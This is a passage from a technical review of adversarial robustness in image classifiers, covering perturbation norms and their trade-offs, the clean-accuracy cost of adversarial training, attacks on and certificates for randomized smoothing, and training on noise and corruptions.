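Paiton and colleagues repeated the comparison with WideResNet-70-16, a much larger network. The two networks had similar distances under ordinary training. Under adversarial training, the WideResNet had longer distances than the ResNet-50, but this gap was much smaller than the gap between ordinary and adversarial training. They conclude that the training method affects distance and curvature much more than architecture or test accuracy does.

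The effect is large enough to be convincing for these networks. However, the CIFAR-10 evidence comes from four networks, each trained once, and both architectures are residual. It doesn't show that architecture is unimportant among adversarially trained networks, or that the result holds for transformers.

### Converting between norms

For a perturbation of n values,

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √n × ‖δ‖∞

The left inequality becomes an equality when only one value changes, and the right one does when every value changes by the same amount. Both inequalities also hold for minimum distances. The smallest ℓ2 perturbation changes the label, and its ℓ∞ size is no larger than its ℓ2 length, so the minimum ℓ∞ distance can't exceed the minimum ℓ2 distance. The same argument applied to the smallest ℓ∞ perturbation proves the other half.

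The inequality leaves a wide range because √n is about 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for ImageNet. An ℓ2 distance of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 guarantees only that the ℓ∞ distance is at least 0.5/55, or about 2.3/255.

Perturbations of the same ℓ1 size can concentrate their changes in a few values or spread them over many. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) kept the total ℓ1 limit fixed and restricted how much any single value could change. On ordinary networks, limiting each value's change to at most 32/255 preserved a median of 97% of the attacks' success. The largest change to any value fell by 80%, and the attack changed nearly three times as many values. Adversarially trained networks responded less consistently.

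Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, ran two attacks with the same ℓ∞ limit on small MNIST networks. One changes every value by the full limit, and the other changes each value in proportion to its gradient, so only the largest change reaches the limit. An ordinary network lost 23.2 points of accuracy under the first attack and 5.5 under the second.

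### A proven trade-off between norms

The norm inequality allows a network to be robust in one norm and weak in another, but doesn't require it. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that for some data a trade-off is unavoidable. Their example has a label y that is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and two kinds of feature:

- **One strong feature**, x₀, equals y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise, where p₀ is at least one half.
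- **Many weak features**, n in all, each follow a bell curve with mean ηy and standard deviation 1. Here η = α/√n, for a positive constant α.

Suppose n is 10,000 and α is 3, so η is 0.03. One weak feature gives almost no information about the label. But for a positive example, the sum of all 10,000 has a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the correct label 99.9% of the time.

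A classifier that uses this sum is robust in ℓ1, because an attacker needs a total change of about 300 to bring a typical sum to zero. It is weak in ℓ∞, because moving every weak feature by 0.06 makes them look exactly like those of the other class. A classifier that uses only x₀ withstands any ℓ∞ perturbation smaller than 1, but an ℓ1 perturbation of size 1 can change its prediction.

Tramèr and Boneh proved that no classifier of these data can do well in both norms. If one attack uses ℓ∞ perturbations up to 2η and another uses ℓ1 perturbations up to 2, the average error over the two is at least 50%, no better than always giving the same answer.

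This is because the two attackers can produce identical data from opposite classes. The ℓ1 attacker takes a positive example and reverses x₀. The ℓ∞ attacker takes a negative example and shifts its weak features from a mean of −η to +η. In both cases, x₀ follows the pattern of a negative example and the weak features follow that of a positive one. The classifier can't tell which class the data came from, so whatever label it returns is wrong for one of the two attacks.

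The proof extends to other pairs of dual norms, but not to ℓ2, which is its own dual. Tramèr and Boneh stress that the example is much simpler than real data. They therefore tested for a trade-off on CIFAR-10, with limits of 4/255 in ℓ∞ and about 7.8 in ℓ1:

| Training | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ attacks | ℓ1 attacks | Worst of both for each image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
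| ℓ∞ | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| ℓ1 | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Both, using the stronger attack for each image | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

Robustness carried over much better from ℓ1 training to ℓ∞ attacks than the other way round. Training on both gave the best combined result, though it was five percentage points below the 66.2% that would have been possible without a trade-off.

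On MNIST, ℓ∞ training raised robust accuracy against ℓ∞ perturbations from 0% to 91.1% but left it at about 12% against ℓ1 perturbations. The network at first looked robust in ℓ1 and ℓ2 under gradient attacks, but label-only attacks showed that it wasn't. Its first layer set pixel values below a threshold to zero, so the gradient at a black pixel was zero. Testing with gradient attacks alone can therefore make robustness appear to transfer between norms when it doesn't.

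### Scores in norms not used for training

Scionis and colleagues provide a more recent comparison, although it uses only gradient attacks and has no ordinary network as a baseline. The table groups 19 of their 20 CIFAR-10 networks by training norm and gives robust accuracy at the standard sizes, from their strongest combination of attacks:

| Trained against | Networks | ℓ1, size 12 | ℓ2, size 0.5 | ℓ∞, size 8/255 |
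|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 11 | 4.4–15.4% | 58.3–70.3% | 51.2–67.9% |
| ℓ2 | 4 | 27.1–43.6% | 70.4–77.1% | 30.1–44.0% |
| ℓ1 | 1 | 51.7% | 62.2% | 35.7% |
| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 1 | 40.3% | 58.9% | 36.0% |
| ℓ0 | 2 | 0–0.3% | 0.9–7.4% | 0% |

The twentieth network scored 0% in all three norms even though its developers trained it against ℓ∞ perturbations, so adversarial training doesn't always lengthen the smallest perturbation.

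Robustness transfers between ℓ2 and ℓ∞ much further than the norm inequality guarantees. If no ℓ∞ perturbation of up to 8/255 changes a prediction, the inequality guarantees only that no ℓ2 perturbation of up to 0.03 changes it. But the 11 ℓ∞-trained networks classify 58% to 70% of images correctly under ℓ2 perturbations of up to 0.5, where the ordinary network on RobustBench scores 0%. Transfer from ℓ∞ to ℓ1 is poor, as it was in Tramèr and Boneh's experiment.

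Two of these networks allow a cleaner comparison. Both are ResNet-18s from the same developers, who trained one against ℓ∞ and the other against ℓ2. Within each norm, the ratio of their Defense Optimality Indices is the ratio of their average found distances:

| Norm | Index, ℓ∞-trained | Index, ℓ2-trained | Distance, ℓ2-trained ÷ ℓ∞-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 24.2% | 64.1% | 2.6 |
| ℓ2 | 56.4% | 82.0% | 1.5 |
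| ℓ∞ | 70.7% | 54.5% | 0.8 |

Switching from ℓ∞ to ℓ2 training shortens this network's ℓ∞ distance by about a quarter and makes its ℓ1 distance more than two and a half times as long. Another pair of networks in the test, also from a single developer, shows the same pattern, with ratios of 2.1, 1.3 and 0.7.

Accuracy at a single perturbation size can miss such differences. At an ℓ2 size of 0.5, the ℓ1-trained network scores 62.2%, slightly below the ℓ∞-trained ResNet-18's 65.3%, but its average ℓ2 distance is 31% longer because it stays correct on more images at larger sizes.

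Training against several norms at once doesn't guarantee a high score in any of them. The only network trained this way in the CIFAR-10 test scores lower in all three norms than the best ℓ2-trained network. It is an older design, so the result is weak evidence of what multi-norm training can now achieve.

Researchers usually judge this kind of training by union accuracy, the share of images that withstand attacks in all the norms. Union accuracy can't exceed the lowest single-norm score, so it is at most 36.0% for this network. *S2O* (2026), which adds a regularization method to multi-norm training, reports the best union accuracy so far at two sets of limits. One set is 2/255 in ℓ∞, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 12 in ℓ1, and the other is 8/255, 1.5 and 12. In each set, the ℓ2 limit is close to the largest ℓ2 length that the ℓ∞ limit allows (0.43 and 1.74). The standard leaderboards instead pair 8/255 with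 an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, which partly explains why ℓ∞-trained networks do so well on the ℓ2 test.

### ImageNet

Scionis and colleagues' ten ImageNet networks were all adversarially trained in ℓ∞. Their robust accuracy is 27% to 54% against ℓ∞ perturbations of size up to 4/255, 1% to 31% against ℓ2 perturbations up to 3.0, and 2% to 41% against ℓ1 perturbations up to 40. Robustness transfers less well to ℓ2 than it does on CIFAR-10, perhaps partly because the ℓ2 test is harder. The ℓ2 limit is about half the ℓ2 length of the longest perturbation that the ℓ∞ limit allows, compared with less than a third on CIFAR-10.

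Networks trained in ℓ∞ can have nearly the same ℓ∞ score but differ greatly in other norms, so the ℓ∞ score isn't enough to predict the others. One of the ten scores 45.3% in ℓ∞, 4.8% in ℓ2 and 8.1% in ℓ1. Another, a vision transformer, scores 46.1%, 25.6% and 36.1%. Their training recipes also differ, so the comparison can't show whether architecture is responsible.

The evidence for a large gain over ordinary training is also weaker on ImageNet. In Khine and colleagues' label-only test, the best untargeted attacks found almost the same median ℓ2 distance for an ordinarily trained transformer as for an adversarially trained one. The sevenfold increase on CIFAR-10 may therefore not hold for larger images, especially in a norm the developers didn't train against.

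### The cost in clean accuracy

In Paiton and colleagues' ResNet-50 comparison, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 95.25% to 90.83%. Bunzel's comparison with ordinary networks puts the average loss between 3.5 and 17.5 points across four RobustBench tests:

| Test | Average clean accuracy | Average loss, same or related architecture | Average loss, same architecture only | Clean accuracy of the ten most robust |
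|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 87.5% | 7.6 points | 7.9 points | 93.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 91.8% | 3.5 points | 4.0 points | 93.8% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 66.6% | 17.5 points | 14.0 points | 74.9% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 73.1% | 8.5 points | 8.5 points | 77.9% |

The loss is larger on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, although the images have the same resolution and the attacker has the same limit. Only two adversarially trained models beat their ordinary counterparts, both by about 0.4 points. The true loss may be larger than these averages, because some robust models had extra training data that the ordinary networks didn't.

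In all four tests, the ten most robust models have higher clean accuracy than the average adversarially trained model. Better training methods, more data and larger networks can improve both robustness and clean accuracy. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested two adversarially trained ImageNet models with the same transformer architecture, Swin-B, and the same number of parameters. The 2022 model scored 75.3% on clean images and 38.8% under AutoAttack at 4/255, while the 2024 model scored 79.1% and 53.1%.

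## How does randomized smoothing fare when it is attacked and not only certified?

For a smoothed classifier, the gap between the certified radius and the smallest perturbation an attack finds depends heavily on the attack. Gradient attacks on CIFAR-10 have found perturbations less than about twice the certified radius, while the smallest found by label-only attacks on ImageNet have been at least 30 times the certified radius.

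### Why the certified radius holds

Cohen and colleagues proved that no perturbation shorter than R in ℓ2 changes the vote, where

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A is the winning class's share of the votes, and p_B is the runner-up's share. Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ converts that proportion back into z. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33.

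The proof works out how fast the winner's share could fall in the worst case:

1. **Shift the cloud.** Adding a perturbation δ to the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ.
2. **Find the worst base classifier.** Many base classifiers would give the winning class a share of p_A at the original image. The one whose share falls most after the shift has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and the cloud moves straight towards it.
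3. **Locate that boundary.** Along the direction of δ, the noise is a bell curve with standard deviation σ. For the winning class to have a share of p_A, the boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from the image.
4. **Recalculate the share.** The shift brings the boundary closer by ‖δ‖, so the winner's share becomes Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ). No base classifier with the same starting share does worse.
5. **Compare with the runner-up.** By the same argument, the runner-up's share rises to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ). The winner stays ahead as long as ‖δ‖ is less than R.

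In practice, Cohen and colleagues assume that every vote the winning class doesn't get goes to one other class. Then p_B = 1 − p_A, and the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.25 and p_A = 0.99, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or 0.58. A perturbation of length 0.3 can lower the winning class's share to 87% at worst, and lowering it to 50% requires a length of at least 0.58.

The simplified formula certifies a smaller radius than the full one when the other votes are spread over several classes. If the winning class has 60% of the votes and the runner-up 10%, then at σ = 0.25 the full formula gives a radius of 0.19 and the simplified one only 0.06. The simplified formula can't certify any radius if the winning class has less than half the votes.

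Cohen and colleagues also proved that the full formula gives the largest radius that can be certified from the vote shares alone. For any perturbation longer than R, there is a base classifier with the same shares whose majority vote changes. If the base classifier is linear and has two classes, R is exactly the minimum distance. A neural network's boundary is curved, so the minimum distance can be larger than R.

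### The limit set by sampling

To estimate p_A, the standard procedure guesses the winning class from 100 noisy copies, then runs 100,000 new ones and uses a lower confidence limit on that class's share. Even if all n copies agree, the true share could be slightly below 1. At 99.9% confidence, the lower limit is 0.001 to the power 1/n, which caps the radius:

| Noisy copies, all agreeing | Lower limit on p_A | Largest radius, σ = 0.25 | Largest radius, σ = 1.0 |
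|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.38 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 0.62 | 2.46 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 0.80 | 3.20 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 0.95 | 3.81 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 1.09 | 4.35 |

A classifier that gives every possible image the same label has an infinite minimum distance, but randomized smoothing with 100,000 noisy copies at σ = 0.25 would certify it only to a radius of 0.95. Ten times as many copies would add just 0.14. This limit is why certified accuracy at a single noise level falls gradually as the radius grows and then drops abruptly to zero.

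Certification also takes a lot of computation. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image, and according to *RRISE* (2026), certifying all 50,000 validation images takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours.

### Attacking the vote

An attack on a smoothed classifier has to change the vote among the base network's predictions on noisy copies of the image. Fooling the base network on the perturbed image without noise is a different task, because the vote doesn't include that prediction.

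Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) explain in *Randomized Smoothing Under Attack* how smoothing moves the decision boundary. If the wrong class occupies a narrow spike pointing towards the image, most noisy copies of a point at the tip fall outside the spike and keep the right label, so the vote changes only further in. If the correct class occupies the narrow region, smoothing brings the boundary closer. In one example on an ImageNet ResNet-50, they attacked the base network and continued in the same direction past its boundary until the vote changed, about 4.0 further on. A distance found on the base network is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound for the smoothed classifier.

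Random votes near the boundary make bisection unreliable. Maho and colleagues ran the same bisection many times and found that its end points clustered tightly around the true boundary only when each vote used many noisy copies. HopSkipJump sometimes crashed because bisection had ended away from the boundary, where all the attack's test points had the same label.

Abstentions also complicate the count, because Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure returns no label when the top class's lead in the vote is too small to be statistically reliable. On ordinary ImageNet images at σ = 0.25, it abstained 12% of the time with 100 noisy copies of each image, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can make abstentions much more common by bringing the vote close to a tie, even inside the certified radius.

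For instance, with 100 copies and two classes, the winner needs 67 votes to pass the test at the usual 0.1% error rate. If p_A is 0.99 and the base classifier is linear, the certified radius is 0.58, but a perturbation of length 0.47 lowers the winner's share to 67%, and the procedure then abstains about half the time. The certificate still holds, because it only rules out a different winner, but an evaluator who counts abstentions as successful attacks would record a distance below the certified radius.

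Each label query also costs as many network runs as there are copies in the vote. At Cohen and colleagues' speed, a search with 2,000 queries and 100,000 copies per vote would take about 61 hours for one ImageNet image. Evaluators can reduce the cost and the randomness in several ways:

- **Use small votes for the search and save the large, fresh one for the final image.** The final check matters more in a long search because, as *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) warns, trying enough candidates will eventually produce a lucky success.
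- **Keep the same noise throughout the search.** This makes the vote repeatable, though the search may then exploit quirks of those particular samples.
- **Average over noise before computing a gradient.** The gradient then describes the whole vote and not a single noisy copy.
- **Certify the wrong answer.** *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) measures the strength of an attack by the certified radius around the perturbed image. This check also tightens the found distance. If a perturbation of length 1.0 produces a wrong label with a certified radius of 0.1, the attacker can move back towards the original by almost 0.1 and still get the wrong label.

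### Gradient attacks that average over noise

Cohen and colleagues tried a gradient attack on their own ImageNet classifier, using 1,000 noisy copies at each of 20 steps. It maximized the average loss over the copies, and they acknowledged that this was not quite the right objective. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, corrected it. Their attack, SmoothAdv, first averages the probability of the correct class over the noisy copies and then takes the loss of that average:

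maximize −log( average over noise η of F(x + δ + η) )

where F is the base network's probability for the correct class.

Whether an attack averages the losses or the probabilities can change which perturbation it selects. Suppose there are two classes and ten noisy copies. Perturbation A reduces the correct class's probability to 0.0001 on one copy and leaves it at 0.9 on the other nine. Perturbation B reduces it to 0.4 on all ten. Cohen and colleagues' objective averages the ten losses, which gives 1.02 for A and 0.92 for B, so A ranks higher even though it changes only one vote. SmoothAdv averages the probabilities before taking the loss, which gives 0.21 for A and 0.92 for B, so B, which changes all ten votes, ranks higher.

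Salman and colleagues attacked Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 models with SmoothAdv. With one noisy copy of the image per step, SmoothAdv did worse than an ordinary attack on the base network. It improved steadily with more copies, up to about 128, which narrowed the gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy. A version that needs no gradients from the network was much weaker, probably because its gradient estimates were too noisy.

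Adversarial training with this attack then raised the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 43% to 58% at radius 0.5 and from 22% to 38% at radius 1.0. The new models' certified accuracies were higher than the old models' accuracies under attack. A better attack can't reverse this ranking, because it could only lower the old models' accuracies and can't push the new models' accuracies below their certified values.

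The same result limits the gap between certificate and attack for the old models. Their accuracy under attack is below the new models' certified accuracy, so the distance at which a given share of images survives must also be smaller. Interpolating between the published accuracies gives:

| Share of images | Certified radius, old models | Found distance, old models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 0.25 | below 0.45 | below 1.8 |
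| 43% | 0.50 | below 0.88 | below 1.8 |
| 32% | 0.75 | below 1.31 | below 1.8 |
| 22% | 1.00 | below 1.83 | below 1.9 |

These ratios come from curves that use the best noise level at each radius, so they don't describe individual images. But they show that the certificates were fairly informative, because the loose proof and the imperfect attack together account for less than a factor of two over this range.

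*Et Tu Certifications* (2023) presents a later attack that uses the certificates to guide its search and may have narrowed the gap further. Its perturbations were consistently closer to the certified radius than those of the attacks it was compared with.

### Label-only attacks on ImageNet

Maho and colleagues attacked smoothed versions of ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet images with three label-only searches, HopSkipJump, SurFree and RayS, using up to 2,000 queries each. Some of the smoothed classifiers used an ordinary network with σ = 0.05 or 0.15, and others used a network trained on noise with σ = 0.25. Each prediction was a vote over 10, 50 or 100 noisy copies of the image.

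The average distances found by the attacks were at least 30 times the certified radii. The noise level affected these distances much less than it affected the certified radii. The noise-trained network at σ = 0.25 had larger certified radii than the ordinary one at σ = 0.15, but the attacks found similar distances for both. Against RayS, the noise-trained network at σ = 0.25 was less robust than the ordinary network without smoothing.

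Part of the gap must come from the attacks. All three found larger distances when each vote used fewer noisy copies, even though the number of copies doesn't move the boundary of the ideal smoothed classifier. Using fewer copies only makes the predictions more random, which disrupts bisection. RayS, which depends least on bisection, was affected least.

The searches were probably unfinished too. In Reza and colleagues' untargeted test on an ordinary ImageNet network, the median distances for HopSkipJump and SurFree fell more than sevenfold between 1,000 and 20,000 queries. If the attacks on the smoothed classifiers could still improve by a similar factor after 2,000 queries, a longer search could reduce a thirtyfold gap to perhaps fourfold or less.

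The certificates also contribute to the gap. At σ = 0.05, even 100,000 unanimous copies certify a radius of only 0.19, so any image with a minimum distance of 5.7 would show a thirtyfold gap however well the attack performed. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains that the certificate for a given noise level depends only on the vote shares and uses no other information about the network. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) cites earlier work that obtained larger radii by also measuring how the vote shares change around the image.

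Dividing the thirtyfold gap exactly between these causes would require knowing the minimum distances. The CIFAR-10 results suggest that a loose proof is not the main cause, since it accounts for less than a factor of two there. However, the ImageNet tests used different networks, most of them trained without noise. A gradient attack that averages over noise, run on the same ImageNet classifiers, would show how much of the gap remains.

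### Found distances inside the certified radius

An attack should almost never find a perturbation that changes the prediction and is smaller than a valid certified radius. At 99.9% confidence, at most about ten certificates in 10,000 should be wrong. More violations than that suggest a mistake in the attack or the certificate.

The evaluator may have made an easy mistake, such as attacking the base network, counting abstentions as successes or accepting a vote that changed by chance. The attack and the certificate may also use different pixel scales. CIFAR-10 networks typically divide each pixel value by about 0.2, so a radius measured after this rescaling is about five times as large as on the original scale. Cohen and colleagues add the noise before rescaling to avoid this problem.

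Rounding errors can make a certified radius slightly too large. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) gives an example in which a linear classifier had a computed radius of 333.6087764918925, but a perturbation of length 333.6087764918924 changed the label. The same paper reports attacks on smoothed classifiers, but *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* reports that attempts to reproduce them failed and suggests that they probably resulted from chance in the votes.

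A larger violation can expose an error in the certificate itself. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) examines AuditVotes, a published smoothing method that discards noisy copies on which the base network is less than 90% confident. Its code uses vote shares among the remaining copies in the standard formula, but the formula's proof applies to shares of all the copies. The fraction of copies kept can change when the image is perturbed, and the formula doesn't account for this.

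If 45% of all copies are confident votes for the winner, 3% are confident votes for the runner-up, and the filter discards the rest, the winner has 94% of the remaining copies. That share gives a claimed radius of 0.38 at σ = 0.25, but putting 45% and 3% into the full formula gives a valid radius of 0.22.

Khilji and colleagues chose 128 CIFAR-10 images without looking at the model's output and searched for label changes inside the claimed radii. They found 12, at distances between 0.864 and 0.986 times a lower limit on the claimed radius, and confirmed each with fresh noise. The correction reduced the share of CIFAR-10 test images certified at radius 0.5 from 60.07% to 32.02%. Ordinary smoothing without the filter certified 39.17%, so the filtered method was worse at this radius, although it had seemed much better before the correction.

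The claimed radii may be wrong in more cases than the 12 violations, because the search can miss label changes that exist. An attack that finds nothing inside the radius therefore doesn't prove the certificate valid.

### Noise levels chosen for each image

Newer methods choose a separate noise level for each image to soften the trade-off between accuracy and certified radius. This gives attackers another target, because a perturbation might change the noise level and therefore the prediction. *Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calculates certificates with and without an attack on the network that chooses the noise, and treats the results without the attack as an idealized case.

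Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, protect the choice of noise level by smoothing it too:

1. A separate network votes, over noisy copies of the image, on which σ to use. On CIFAR-10 the options are 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0.
2. The certified radius of this vote shows how far the image can move before the choice of σ might change.
3. The main classifier votes on the label using the chosen σ, which gives a second radius.
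4. The smaller of the two radii is the certificate, and the two error probabilities add up.

If the choice of noise level σ is certified to a radius of 0.6 and the label to 0.9, the final radius is 0.6. The proof requires σ to stay constant only within that radius. Certification took 22.6 seconds per image on one GPU, compared with 14.1 for ordinary smoothing.

The base classifiers use denoised smoothing, in which a diffusion model removes the noise from each copy before an image classifier labels it. Multiscale is an earlier method that also adapts the noise to the image. These are the certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 noisy copies:

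| Method | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 35.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 38.2% | 19.5% | 0% |
| Fixed σ = 1.0 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 25.2% | 14.5% | 4.9% |
| Multiscale | 76.5% | 39.2% | 28.5% | 16.0% | 5.3% |
| Dual smoothing | 70.5% | 45.3% | 34.2% | 17.8% | 6.7% |

On ImageNet the results were:

| Method | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
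|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| Fixed σ = 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Multiscale | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
| Dual smoothing | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

Dual smoothing beats Multiscale at most radii, but a fixed σ of 0.5 does better up to a radius of 1.25 on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 on ImageNet. Adapting the noise lets one classifier keep reasonable accuracy at small radii without dropping to zero at large ones. This comparison slightly favours the adaptive methods, because their developers fine-tuned them but used existing fixed-noise classifiers unchanged.

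On ImageNet, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 has risen since 2019 from Cohen and colleagues' 49% and Salman and colleagues' 56% to 64.4%, with much larger networks. But on CIFAR-10, none of the methods in the table matches Salman and colleagues' best models, which used extra training data and reached 63% at radius 0.5 and 34% at 1.25. Salman and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and reported the best of many models at each radius, so part of the difference may come from how each group ran its test.

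*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher certified accuracies on CIFAR-10, 81.1% at radius 0.5 and 75.2% at radius 1.0, without training the network on noise. These figures need to be read differently because the method estimates how noise would affect the network's output instead of running the network on noisy copies of the image. It treats the network as nearly linear around the image and samples from an approximate distribution of the class probabilities.

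The approximation gives very different results from the vote it is meant to replace. At σ = 0.5, it labels 85.4% of unperturbed images correctly, while ordinary smoothing of a network trained without noise gets only 8.4% right. Cohen and colleagues' proof requires a lower limit on the vote share under real noise. Lin and colleagues bound the error of only one step in their approximation, and only when the noise has a small effect on the network's output. They therefore haven't shown that their radii hold for the actual smoothed classifier, and these accuracies shouldn't be ranked alongside those from sampled votes.

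## Does training for common corruptions move the decision boundary away?

Training for common corruptions moves the decision boundary only slightly, and sometimes not at all. On CIFAR-10, the best augmentation methods raise accuracy under a moderate ℓ2 attack by 7 to 12 percentage points, but the standard ℓ∞ attack still defeats almost every prediction. On ImageNet, the ℓ2 gain nearly disappears.

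### From errors in noise to distance

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that any classifier that makes mistakes in random noise should also have errors very close to its clean images. They start with a flat boundary at distance d from the image and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. As in the proof of the certified radius, only the noise in the direction of the boundary matters, however many values the image has. If a share μ of the noisy copies crosses, then

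d = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

The certified radius of a smoothed classifier has the same form as this formula, but it guarantees that the majority vote over noisy copies of the input stays the same within that radius. The formula here describes the base network and is exact only if the decision boundary is flat.

With noise of σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the distance to the nearest error is 0.23. On CIFAR-10, this noise has a typical length of 5.5, so a network that correctly labels 99% of an image's noisy copies has an error more than 20 times closer to the image than a typical noisy copy is. If each image had only three values, the noise would have a typical length of 0.17, and the nearest error would be farther away than a typical noisy copy.

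The formula also shows why better accuracy in noise adds so little distance:

| Error rate in noise, σ = 0.1 | Distance to a flat boundary |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 |
| 0.01% | 0.37 |
| 1 in 3.5 million | 0.50 |

Each tenfold reduction in errors adds about 0.1 or less to the distance to the decision boundary. To reach 0.5, the perturbation limit on the CIFAR-10 ℓ2 leaderboard, a network would have to classify almost every image with this noise correctly. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on noise with σ = 0.15, and it labelled 99.9% of the noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

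### How well the formula fits

If the decision boundary is curved, the formula can give a distance that is too small or too large. Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier is correct everywhere within 5.7 of an image and wrong everywhere beyond. About 1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.1 land outside that radius, so the formula gives 0.23, but the true distance is 5.7. If the wrong class instead occupies a very thin spike that almost touches the image, random noise will almost never hit it, and the formula gives a distance that is far too large.

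Ford and colleagues have a theorem that covers every boundary, but it applies to noisy images. It uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to show that at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. In the first example, a typical noisy copy is 5.54 from the clean image and therefore about 0.17 from the nearest error, which is within the limit of 0.23. The clean image can still be much farther from the nearest error.

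The formula therefore has to be tested on clean images. For each test image, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which the network mislabels 1% of noisy copies, then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent (PGD). If the boundary is flat, the distance to that error should be 2.33 times the noise level. The results for ordinary and noise-trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet were mostly close to this prediction. However, the search only covered perturbations up to length 1, and the plots show medians over groups of 50 images, which hides much of the variation.

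One ImageNet photograph of a panda illustrates that variation. The network labelled 0.1% of its noisy copies "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08, so the formula puts the boundary at a distance of 0.246. A targeted attack found a poodle label at 0.189, but an untargeted attack found a different label, "indri", at 0.024. The formula therefore estimated the distance to the class found by noise fairly well, but overestimated the distance to the nearest error found by a factor of about ten.

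The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network departed most from the line, with distances longer than the formula gives. Training on noise mainly raised the noise level networks could tolerate, while adversarial training mainly raised the distance to the boundary. The formula may underestimate this distance because it attributes all the errors to a single boundary. If ten flat boundaries lay equally far away in perpendicular directions, each would cause errors on about 0.1% of the noisy copies, and the distance would be 0.31 instead of 0.23. The flatter boundaries that Paiton and colleagues found after adversarial training would not by themselves explain the longer distances.

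The link between robustness to noise and robustness to small perturbations does not hold on MNIST. An adversarially trained network that resists small ℓ∞ perturbations correctly classified only 78.2% of images with added noise of σ = 0.3, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. Ford and colleagues attribute this to the network's thresholding of pixel values, which also made gradient attacks less effective in Tramèr and Boneh's tests.

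They also propose measuring accuracy in noise as a check on new defences that takes little compute. Several published defences that only masked their gradients were no more accurate in Gaussian noise than an undefended network. The MNIST network would also have failed this check, although its resistance to small ℓ∞ perturbations was real, so failing is a reason to suspect a defence but doesn't prove that it is ineffective.

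### Training on the most damaging noise

In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020), Rusak, Schott and colleagues tried to improve on Gaussian noise by training a small second network to generate the noise that does the most harm. This generator changes each pixel independently, and its noise has a fixed length, but training can adjust how often large and small changes occur. The classifier and the generator train against each other. Half of each batch stays clean, and a fifth receives noise from earlier versions of the generator so that the classifier stays robust to that noise.

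To measure robustness, they drew a random noise pattern for each image and increased its strength until the label changed. The table gives the median length of noise needed on ImageNet with ResNet-50, along with accuracy on corrupted images and under gradient attacks:

| Training | Gaussian noise needed | Learned noise needed | ImageNet-C | ℓ2 attack, size 0.12 | ℓ∞ attack, size 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
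| Ordinary | 39.0 | 15.7 | 39.2% | 41.1% | 18.1% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 74.8 | 31.8 | 49.4% | 49.0% | 28.1% |
| Learned noise | 136.7 | 95.4 | 51.1% | 50.1% | 28.6% |
| Adversarial | not given | not given | 29.1% | 58.1% | 58.5% |

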